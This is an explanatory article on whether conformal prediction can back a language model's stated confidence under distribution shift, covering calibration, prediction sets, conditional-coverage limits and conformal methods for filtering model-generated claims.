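# Can conformal prediction support a language model's statements of confidence when conditions change?

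## What do conformal prediction and a spoken "90% sure" each promise?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state how sure they are of an answer. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, calculating 952 − 55. It answers 897 and states its confidence as 61%. The answer is correct, but this doesn't show whether 61% was the right confidence, since the model could have given the same answer with "99%" or "5%". The 61% is accurate only if about 61% of all the answers the model gives with that confidence are correct.

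Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the output of any predictive model to produce a set of possible answers. The user first picks a rate, say 90%, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the right answer at least that often. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. The guarantee has a short proof and holds even for poor models and small samples, but it requires new questions to resemble the ones on which the user tuned the method. Language models in daily use get unfamiliar questions and go through updates, so it is unclear how much the guarantee can support a model's "90% sure".

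### When a confidence statement is calibrated

A verbal confidence statement is a model's own words about how sure it is, either as a number ("90% sure") or as a phrase ("probably"). Researchers usually get the number by asking for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a request for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 to each of 200 four-option questions. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply. The number differs from the probabilities that the model computes internally for each next token (a word or piece of a word). Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that those probabilities concern wording, so if a claim has many possible paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the claim is likely to be true.

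Confidence statements are calibrated when, at every confidence level, the stated number matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers stated with "80%" confidence are correct. In symbols, P(answer correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that a constant forecast equal to the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. A model that gets 70% of its questions right and says "70% sure" every time would be calibrated, but its listeners would learn nothing about which answers to doubt. The training that Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3 had a similar limitation. Their target confidence for each arithmetic question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They concede that "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore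 get low confidence, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model. A calibrated 61% describes the accuracy of a group of answers that includes the current one.

A confidence phrase has no number to check until someone assigns it one. Lin, Hilton and Evans used five labels, each covering a band of 20 percentage points, and read each label as the midpoint of its band, so "medium" meant 50%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose *ConfTuner* method trains models to state calibrated confidence, declined to assign numbers to "high", "medium" and "low" because the probabilities behind those words are undefined. They measured only whether right answers drew stronger words than wrong ones. We also can't simply use the meanings that people give to such words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models put probability phrases in much the same order as people do but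 attach higher numbers to them.

Even strong models can state probabilities that are badly off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. An audit left 87 valid ones. The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%. It gave only one problem 90% and did not solve it, but one problem is too few to judge how often this model is right when it is "90% sure". The model was also predicting whether it would succeed at research, which is harder to predict than whether a finished answer is right. Its ranking of the problems was still informative, since a randomly chosen solved problem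 had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

Results on ordinary questions are more mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, since superseded, and ranked them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The two best scored 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and giving a probability of 25% each time. That doesn't by itself show they were poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how informative the probabilities are. For example, a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. A calibrated model's expected score can't be higher than that, because the expected squared gap when it gives a probability p is p(1 − p), which never exceeds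 0.25. The worst model in the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and the model in the conjecture study scored 0.351, so neither can have been calibrated.

### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. For a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, it goes like this.

1. Hold back n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. This is the calibration set.
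2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits what the model predicts, with higher meaning worse. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use 1 minus the probability that the model gives the candidate. Compute this score for the right answer to each calibration question.
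3. Choose a target error rate α, the share of misses one is willing to accept. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep each one whose score is at or below the threshold. The candidates that remain form the prediction set.

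If n = 19 and α = 0.1, then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.72, and a new question has four options, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score | At or below 0.72? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

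The prediction set is {A, B}. The 90% guarantee comes from the calibration questions, not from the model's own probabilities for A and B, which add up to 0.85. If the model had more often given the right answers to those questions a very low probability, the 18th score might have been 0.92, and the set would have included C. Overconfidence therefore makes the sets larger. A very good record on the calibration questions could lower the threshold so far that a set is empty, as this one would be at 0.40.

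Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so squaring every score and the threshold leaves the same candidates in the set. A model whose probabilities are far too high can therefore still be used if they are roughly in the right order. The order also determines how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores rank cases by how wrong the model is, easy questions get small sets and hard ones get large sets. If the scores are random noise, the method still reaches its 90%, but each set is a random selection of answers, large enough to reach that rate.

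### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is about ranks. It adds a twentieth score to the 19 calibration scores, the score of the right answer to the new question. This score exists, although in practice nobody knows it because nobody yet knows the right answer. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

The 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall into any of them. The threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, so 18 of the 20 gaps lie below it. The prediction set includes the right answer exactly when that answer's score does not exceed the threshold, so it includes the right answer with probability 18/20, or 90%.

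With n calibration questions, the same count gives a coverage (the chance that the set contains the right answer) of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage. The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new question, and leaving it out can noticeably lower coverage in small samples. With ten calibration questions, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of those ten but a new question only 9 times in 11, about 82%. The formula gives the tenth instead. With fewer than nine calibration questions, it gives a position past the end of the list, and only a set containing every candidate can guarantee 90%.

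All of this is counting except for the words "equally likely", which depend on exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. For example, if we shuffle an exam bank, use the first 19 questions for calibration and treat the 20th as new, the 20 questions are exchangeable because only chance determined which one came last.

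The scores must be exchangeable, and a careless set-up can break exchangeability even when the calibration questions are similar to the new ones. A model tends to give inflated probabilities to answers it saw in training. If it was trained on the calibration questions, their scores will be too low, the threshold will be too low as well, and the prediction sets for new questions will miss the correct answer more often than α allows. A public benchmark is therefore a risky calibration set for a language model trained on much of the public web. The model, prompt wording and sampling settings must also stay as they were during calibration, because together they determine the score.

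In conformal prediction, the 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all questions and all the calibration sets one might have drawn. It is not guaranteed for any particular question or group of questions. The user sets this figure once for the whole method, whereas a model stating its confidence produces a figure for each answer.

### Three ways for conditions to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the calibration cases and the process that produces the cases encountered in use. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the process changes. The type of shift determines what one would need to know to repair the guarantee.

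In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, while the chance of each answer being right, given the question, stays the same. Suppose a company calibrates a model on questions that are mostly school mathematics and then opens it to a public that asks mostly about law. If the model is weaker at law, the right answers to legal questions tend to have higher scores than those in the calibration set, and more than one in ten ends up above the threshold. If the model is stronger at law, coverage holds, but the sets are larger than they need to be. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats covariate shift as normal in deployment, since developers calibrate on historical or benchmark data while users' behaviour keeps changing.

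In label shift, the reverse case, the mix of right answers changes, but the kinds of questions that go with each answer stay the same. For example, a model that sorts claims into true and false might be calibrated on an even mix of the two. If its prediction sets contain the right verdict for 98% of the true claims and 82% of the false ones, its overall coverage is 90%. On a forum where four claims in five are false, coverage would drop to about 85%, even though the model handles each kind of claim as well as before.

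Concept shift changes the relation between questions and their answers. After an election changes the prime minister, a model trained before it still gives the old answer to "Who is the prime minister?" a high probability. Updating the model also counts as concept shift. The questions and their right answers stay the same, but the new version assigns different probabilities, so a score of 0.72 no longer means what it did when the user set the threshold. Concept shift is the hardest of the three shifts to correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that one can estimate the size of a covariate or label shift without knowing how questions and answers are related. Under concept shift, that relation has itself changed, and finding out how usually requires new questions with known answers.

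Real shifts usually combine more than one category. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems with a single right answer, then tested it on questions with several, such as naming any prime number below 208. The subject matter changed, and GPT-3's median accuracy rose from 21% on the training tasks to 65% on the new ones. They describe the change in accuracy as a shift in labels, where the label is whether the model's own answer was correct. The model's stated confidence did not rise enough, and on average it missed the actual accuracy by 16 percentage points. The study did not use a conformal method, but the model's calibration, like conformal coverage, was a property of one population of questions and did not hold on another.

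## Does 90% coverage license saying "I am 90% sure of this answer"?

Suppose nothing has shifted, so the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. A language model answers 1,000 of them, and a conformal method with a 90% target gives each question a prediction set, with sizes that vary from question to question.

| Size of set | Questions | Sets with the right answer | Coverage |
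|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Two answers | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Three or more | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All sizes | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Coverage is exactly 90%. But if the model said "I am 90% sure" of its top answer every time, that figure would be too low for the 700 one-answer sets, where the answer is right 95% of the time. It would be far too high for the 100 largest sets. Only 55% of those sets contain the right answer, so the top answer can be right at most 55% of the time.

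These numbers are invented, but real tests show the same pattern. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, drew five answers from a language model for each problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. They scored the answers with a separate verifier and used a single conformal threshold to choose which ones to keep. With a 90% target, the kept answers included a right one for 90.4% of the problems overall but for only 56.4% in the worst-covered difficulty group. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the figures were 80.0% and 65.1%.

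### A set and its top answer

For the 200 two-answer sets in the table, 90% is the chance that one of the two answers is correct. Only one can be correct, so their individual chances add up to 90%. If the model usually ranks the better answer first, its top answer is right between 45% and 90% of the time, and the coverage figure can't narrow that range.

For Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the main difference between prediction sets and calibrated probabilities is that a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision. A set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so its reader has to find a way to choose among them. Some readers might treat every member as equally likely and everything outside the set as impossible, which ignores the 10% of cases in which the set misses the right answer. Others might keep their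 own prior ranking of the answers but rescale the probabilities so that the set gets 90% and the remaining answers share 10%. Hullman and colleagues class this as a mistaken belief too, because it treats the average coverage over all sets as the probability that this one contains the right answer.

The top answer can also be right more often than the sets contain the right answer. In the GSM8K test, the verifier's top-ranked answer was right for 96.4% of the problems, and for 86.5% in the worst group. Both figures were higher than the corresponding coverage of the sets, even though the sets held 4.4 of the five answers on average. Any set that isn't empty includes the top-ranked answer, so at least 6% of the sets must have been empty. Saying "90% sure" of the top answer would have understated its accuracy. The accuracy of a single answer can therefore be higher or lower than the coverage.

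### Answering only when the set has one member

The model could answer only when its prediction set has a single member, which is then its top answer, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. In the table, 95% of the answers given this way are right, but the 90% guarantee does not ensure high accuracy on them.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate for yes/no questions. A set containing both "yes" and "no" is never wrong, and an empty set is always wrong. All the misses therefore fall on the empty sets and the one-answer sets, which gives

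error rate of one-answer sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, α is 0.1 and no set is empty. If 70% of the sets have one answer, 14% of those answers are wrong. If only 20% have one answer, half of those answers are wrong, so the system's single answers are no more accurate than random guesses, even though its sets still have 90% coverage. When a question has more than two possible answers, larger sets can miss too, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate for single answers. For the table, that limit is 14% and the actual error rate is 5%.

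A user can estimate this error rate on a batch of new questions by counting the empty and one-answer sets, without knowing any right answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy when α is large and there are few one-answer sets. The formula is exact only if the method receives the right answer after every prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the user has to allow for chance variation in which questions it contains.

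Any rule for choosing when to speak can cause the same problem. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data with a target error rate of 1%. A chemist would pursue the compounds whose prediction set contained only "active", but more than 30% of those sets were wrong. Choosing cases by their predictions breaks exchangeability, because the chosen cases are no longer a random draw from the pool that supplied the calibration cases.

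Jin and Ren's remedy is to apply the same selection to the calibration cases. With a language model, we would check each calibration question to see whether the system would have spoken if that question had been the new one. We would then compute the threshold from the scores of only the questions that pass. The 90% coverage holds among the questions on which the system speaks, provided the rule for speaking does not depend on the order of the calibration questions. The selection leaves fewer questions to calibrate on. The new threshold may also be looser, in which case a set that qualified because it had one answer can end up with two.

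### Why no method can promise 90% for every question

A person asking one question wants the 90% to apply to that question. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, which is the chance that the set contains the right answer given the particular question or the group it belongs to. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to make up for it.

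Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, used a lemma by the statisticians Lei and Wasserman to prove that useful conditional coverage for every individual question is impossible without assumptions about the data. The proof compares two possible distributions of the data.

1. Pick a question so rare that it almost never turns up in a calibration set, and pick any candidate answer to it, however absurd.
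2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that this absurd answer is the right one.
3. Calibration sets look the same in both worlds, because they almost never include the question. The method therefore puts the absurd answer in its set equally often in both.
4. In the second world the answer is right, so a method with 90% conditional coverage has to include it at least 90% of the time. It must then do so in the real world as well.

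The same holds for every other candidate, so on a question with four options, the sets must contain at least 3.6 options on average. A method that ignored the question and returned all four options 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do just as well. When the answer is a number, the prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

Strictly, the theorem applies to questions that each have zero probability, like exact points on a continuous scale, whereas any particular wording of a typed question has some chance of recurring. Vovk notes that a method can calibrate on earlier instances of the same question if there are enough of them, and a 90% target requires at least nine. A help desk might have that many for its most common queries. But suppose a question makes up one in a million of those asked, and the calibration set has 1,000 questions. The chance that it appears there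 is at most 0.1%, so by the same argument, the set must still include every candidate answer at least 89.9% of the time.

A method can approach conditional coverage as the calibration set grows if it assumes something about the data, for example that similar questions have similar distributions of answers. Its guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all questions, which is a weaker goal than 90% for every question. A crude way to do this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 1% of all questions, so even if they all fell in one such group, that group would still have 90% coverage. However, this makes the sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical answers, no assumption-free method can do essentially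 better. The goal is hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of, such as one made up of just the questions that the method handles worst.

### Groups chosen in advance

The impossibility results don't rule out a guarantee for a list of groups the user fixes beforehand. The simplest method, which Vovk describes, is to sort the questions into categories that don't overlap, such as law, medicine and mathematics, and compute a separate threshold for each from its own calibration questions. The proof from ranks then applies within each category.

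Real groups overlap. A question can be about law, written in Polish and unusually long. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by starting from another way of writing conditional coverage. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every question x if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{right answer in set} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each f gives some questions more weight than others, so the condition requires coverage to come out at 1 − α under every possible weighting. If the only f is a constant, this is ordinary marginal coverage. If f can also be an indicator that equals 1 inside a chosen group and 0 outside, coverage has to be right within that group too. The user decides how many such functions to include.

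To meet these conditions, the method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the question. Each question's threshold is the sum of the adjustments for the groups it belongs to. The method uses quantile regression to fit the adjustments so that about 90% of the scores in each group are at or below their thresholds. The fit includes the new question, with a trial value for its unknown score. Including the new question serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

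For every group G on the list, coverage is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of all questions. With 1,000 calibration questions and five groups that each make up at least 20% of the questions, coverage in every group is between 90% and 92.5%. For a group that makes up only 1%, the 90% floor still holds, but the upper bound is above 100% and so the sets may be much larger than they need to be. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% in every group.

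We can also group questions by difficulty. For example, a preliminary threshold fitted on separate data could pick out the questions that would get three or more answers. These questions form a legitimate group because we can identify them without knowing the right answers. Their coverage would then rise from the 55% in the table to at least 90%, but their sets would be even larger. Ye and colleagues did something similar, using Gibbs and colleagues' method to vary the threshold smoothly with the average verifier score. On GSM8K, coverage in the worst group rose from 56.4% to 86.4%, and the sets became smaller. Coverage was still below 90% because the guarantee applied to smooth weightings of difficulty, not to each difficulty group separately. It was also no better than the verifier's top answer achieved alone on this fairly easy benchmark.

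A guarantee for law questions and another for Polish questions do not guarantee coverage for law questions in Polish, unless the user also lists that combination. Adding groups brings the guarantee closer to the individual question, but only up to a point. Barber and colleagues measured how rich a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the calibration set, one can get near-optimal prediction intervals for a simple type of data. If it is more than about twice the number of available cases, one is left with the crude method of aiming for 99%.

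### From sets to calibrated probabilities

"I am 90% sure" expresses a probability, which raises the question of whether a method as free of assumptions as conformal prediction could supply that number directly. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, answered this question for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a model's answer is right. They start from any score between 0 and 1 that the model gives its answer, and connect three things that can be built from it.

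- A calibrated probability that the answer is right.
- A confidence interval for the share of right answers at a given score, such as "between 85% and 95% of answers with this score are right".
- A prediction set for the outcome itself, which is "right", "wrong" or both.

Calibrated probabilities and valid intervals are nearly interchangeable. If a probability is calibrated to within 5 percentage points, adding and subtracting 5 points gives a valid interval. Conversely, the midpoint of a valid interval is a probability calibrated to within half the interval's width.

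When the score is continuous, no two answers get exactly the same one. Gupta and colleagues proved that, in this case, an interval for the probability that an answer is right can be valid for all possible data only if it also works as a prediction set, meaning that it contains the outcome itself (1 for right, 0 for wrong) at least 1 − α of the time. Because each score occurs only once, we can't tell from the data whether the answers each have a 50% chance of being right or are certainly right or certainly wrong in an erratic pattern. An interval that allows for the second case has to extend to 0 or 1.

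Such intervals are too wide to be useful. With α = 0.1, there is always some data distribution for which they are at least 0.4 wide on average, however many calibration questions one collects. The corresponding calibration error is at least 20 percentage points. This rules out an assumption-free guarantee for Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two standard ways of correcting a model's probabilities, because both pass the score through a smooth, strictly increasing curve that keeps different scores different. They may still work well in practice, but only because real data are easier than the worst case.

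Binning avoids the problem by giving many answers the same score. One divides the range of scores into, say, ten bins, counts how many held-out answers in each bin were right, and reports that share for every new answer in the bin. Gupta and colleagues bound the error by

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N,

where B is the number of bins, N is the number of held-out answers in the bin and V is the variance of their outcomes. The bound holds for all bins at once with probability 1 − α. Take ten bins, α = 0.1 and a bin in which 90% of the answers were right. With 1,000 held-out answers in that bin, the reported 90% is within about 5 points of the truth. With 100, the bound is 27 points, which is almost useless. More bins make the probabilities more specific but leave fewer answers to check each one.

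A model that states its confidence in whole percentages can give at most 101 different values, so its statements are already binned and the impossibility result does not apply. We can collect the held-out answers given with "90%", count how many were right, and correct the number to match. The same method works for phrases such as "likely". In the table, the size of the prediction set could serve as the bin, and a system that said "95% sure" for one-answer sets would be calibrated. That 95% would come from counting right answers among one-answer sets, not from the conformal guarantee.

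### How far one calibration set can be off

Marginal coverage also averages over possible calibration sets, but in practice a company draws one set, computes a threshold from it and uses that threshold for months. If the threshold happens to be too low, coverage stays below 90% for that whole period.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the cases are independent draws and no two scores are equal, the coverage from one calibration set approximately follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target, this gives the following spread.

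| Calibration questions | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | about 0.90 | 0.01 |

According to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), about 96% of calibration sets with 1,000 questions give coverage between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 questions sufficient for most purposes. With 19 questions, as in the earlier example, average coverage is still exactly 90%, but about 42% of calibration sets give less than 90%, and 8% give less than 80%.

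A user who wants at least 90% coverage from a single calibration set can set a higher target. Vovk gives a simple rule: reduce the error rate α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance that coverage falls below 90%. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the target becomes about 94%. Vovk points out that the rule is crude, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution lowers the target to about 91.5%.

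The same arithmetic limits group guarantees. If each group has its own threshold, how far a group's coverage strays from 90% depends on the number of calibration questions in that group. A company with 1,000 questions divided equally among ten subjects has 100 for each, so coverage within a subject is typically off by about 3 percentage points.

### Is an average worth promising?

Critics think marginal coverage is too weak a basis for decisions about individuals. Barber and colleagues write that a patient who gets an inaccurate prediction takes no comfort in another patient's precise one. Vovk describes a method that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that neither group would be happy to hear its error rate described as 5%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) adds that a method can reach 90% while covering only the easy cases,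 where people need the least help. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value.

There is still a good case for the modest guarantee of coverage. It holds for any model and any score, including those for which Gupta and colleagues showed that assumption-free calibration is impossible. It also needs little data, whereas the number of cases needed to calibrate a full set of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Hullman and colleagues, though sceptical, accept that a short list can direct a busy doctor's attention to a few diagnoses and show that more than one fits the evidence. They also cite a result that prediction sets are optimal for people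 who want to make the worst case as good as possible.

The critics' objection also applies to calibrated confidence statements, because calibration is an average too. It averages over the answers that the model gave with the same confidence, whereas marginal coverage averages over all questions.

With 90% coverage, a firm that handles 1,000 questions a day can plan for about 100 answer sets without the right answer and decide whether that is acceptable. Someone who asks a single question, however, learns how reliable the service is overall. The service could truthfully tell that person, "For at least 90% of questions like those we tested, our list contains the right answer."

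## How can a prediction set be put into a sentence?

Suppose someone asks a language model when a little-known poet was born, and the model is unsure. It could attach a percentage or a "probably" to its best guess. It could also change its claim by offering two possible years, leaving the date out of a longer biography, replying "in the early 1960s", or declining to answer. These last four options are less informative than a single year, but also less likely to be wrong. Researchers have built conformal methods around all four.

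A sentence can have a coverage guarantee because it stands for a set of possibilities. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, identify a statement with the set of all statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and the same claim about every other place in the state. If the set contains the true answer, the sentence is true. So if a method gives these sets 90% coverage, at least 90% of the sentences will be true.

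### Listing the alternatives

For a multiple-choice question, the set {A, B} becomes "A or B". An open-ended question has no fixed list of candidates to score. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that one can still define the set of all texts that score below some threshold, but there is no practical way to write out or describe that set. A language model only provides sample answers, one at a time.

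Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the list from those samples.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already on the list, or if the model gave it too low a probability.
3. Otherwise add it to the list, and stop if a confidence score for the whole list is high enough. If not, sample again, up to a fixed maximum (20 samples in their tests).

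If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being right, the list would need seven samples to bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 10% (0.7⁷ is about 0.08). In practice the chance is unknown and varies from question to question, so the user has to set three thresholds (for similarity, quality and stopping) by trying them on calibration questions.

### Setting several thresholds with Learn-then-Test

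Split conformal prediction finds one threshold by sorting one list of scores, so it can't set three thresholds at once. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn-then-Test, a method for choosing settings by testing hypotheses, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2021.

1. Draw up a finite number of settings, each of which fixes a value for every threshold.
2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its error rate is above the tolerated rate ε.
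3. Run the setting on n calibration questions and count the misses. The p-value is the probability of seeing that few misses, or fewer, if the error rate were exactly ε. In symbols, it is P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ misses).
4. Accept the settings with small p-values, using a correction for the number of tests, so that the chance of accepting any bad setting is at most δ.

For example, with 100 calibration questions, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a setting that misses on four questions has a p-value of 2.4%, and one that misses on five has a p-value of 5.8%. A user who tests only one setting can therefore accept it if it misses on at most four. Testing more settings requires stronger evidence for each one. To limit this increase, Quach and colleagues use some of the calibration data to rank the promising settings, then test them in order on the remaining data and stop at the first one that fails. From the accepted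 settings, they pick the one with the best balance of short lists and few wasted samples.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions get a list that contains an acceptable answer. Unlike marginal coverage, this limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to coverage below 1 − ε. But it requires independent draws from the same distribution, not just exchangeability.

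A system calibrated this way could say, "For at least 90% of questions like this one, at least one answer on our list is acceptable", and the chance that calibration had gone wrong and made this false would be at most 5%. An answer is acceptable if it passes an automatic check. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. For chest X-ray reports, a classifier had to assign the same 14 labels to the generated report as to a radiologist's. On these two tasks and on news summaries, the average error rate never exceeded the target.

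A sentence that lists the whole prediction set doesn't commit to one answer. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, object that the guarantee may have little immediate use, because people still have to decide which output is acceptable. That may be easy with three birth years, but choosing among three X-ray reports takes a radiologist.

Sampling also limits which error rates are achievable. If the right answer to 15% of questions never turns up in 20 samples, no choice of thresholds can bring coverage to 90%. To address this, Noorani and colleagues add a label, "Everything Else", for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes this label always covers the right answer.

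To decide when the "Everything Else" label is needed, the method estimates the chance that the right answer is still unseen. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If ten samples give "12" six times, "14" twice, and "15" and "18" once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. The method also estimates how much one more sample would reduce this chance, using 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples. In this example, the reduction is 2 percentage points. Sampling stops when the expected reduction becomes too small. A conformal threshold then selects the members of the set, with "Everything Else" as the last resort.

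Noorani and colleagues compared the two methods on 300 GSM8K problems with a 95% target and the same average number of samples. Their sets needed the "something else" label 16% of the time, compared with 70% for sets from conformal language modeling, which they extended to allow the label. A set with the label might read "12, 14 or something else". That statement is always true, and the reader learns from it only which answers the model generated.

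### Deleting doubtful claims

A biography contains many claims, so a list of alternative biographies would be hard to use. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, instead starts with one long answer and deletes claims so that, with a chosen probability, the remaining claims are all true.

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, writes an answer. A further prompt has it split the answer into separate claims.
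2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most successful one counts how many of five other answers to the same question contain the claim. Unlike a nonconformity score, it is higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. People mark the claims in each calibration answer as true or false. The nonconformity score of the whole answer is the highest confidence score among its false claims, because a filter has to delete everything up to that level to remove them all.
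4. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from these nonconformity scores.
5. In a new answer, the method deletes every claim whose confidence score is not above the threshold. GPT-4 then joins the remaining claims into a text.

One example, adapted from their paper, is the answer "Abraham Lincoln, born in Idaho, was the 16th US president and is best known for leading the country through the Civil War." The scores below are invented.

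| Claim | True? | Confidence score | Kept at a threshold of 2? | Kept at a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was born in Idaho | no | 2 | no | no |
| He was the 16th president | yes | 5 | yes | yes |
| He is best known for leading the country through the Civil War | yes | 4 | yes | no |

At a threshold of 2, the method deletes only the false birthplace. At 4, it also deletes the true claim about the Civil War, and at 5 it deletes everything. If this were a calibration answer, its nonconformity score would be 2.

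The usual rank argument shows that a new answer's nonconformity score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the method has deleted every false claim. With α = 0.1, one can therefore say, "In at least 90% of the answers we filter this way, every remaining claim is true." The 90% applies to whole answers and assumes that GPT-4 neither adds nor drops a claim when it joins the remaining claims together.

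An answer with no claims left counts as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the threshold may be high enough to make answers uninformative or empty. In their test on biographies, they raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. The test used only 50 answers, which they checked by hand.

Deletion can also remove context that readers need. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four men of that name and added that it was unclear which one was meant. The filtered version described only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. Readers could not tell from this version that the name was ambiguous or that the method had deleted anything.

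### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold for all answers gives only marginal coverage. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left errors more often in biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors. They replaced the single threshold with one from Gibbs and colleagues that varies by question, which extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance. The filter then keeps fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones. With their confidence scores, the filter could not remove every false claim from biographies without removing most of the text, so they allowed up to three, which changes the guaranteed sentence to "At most three of these claims are false."

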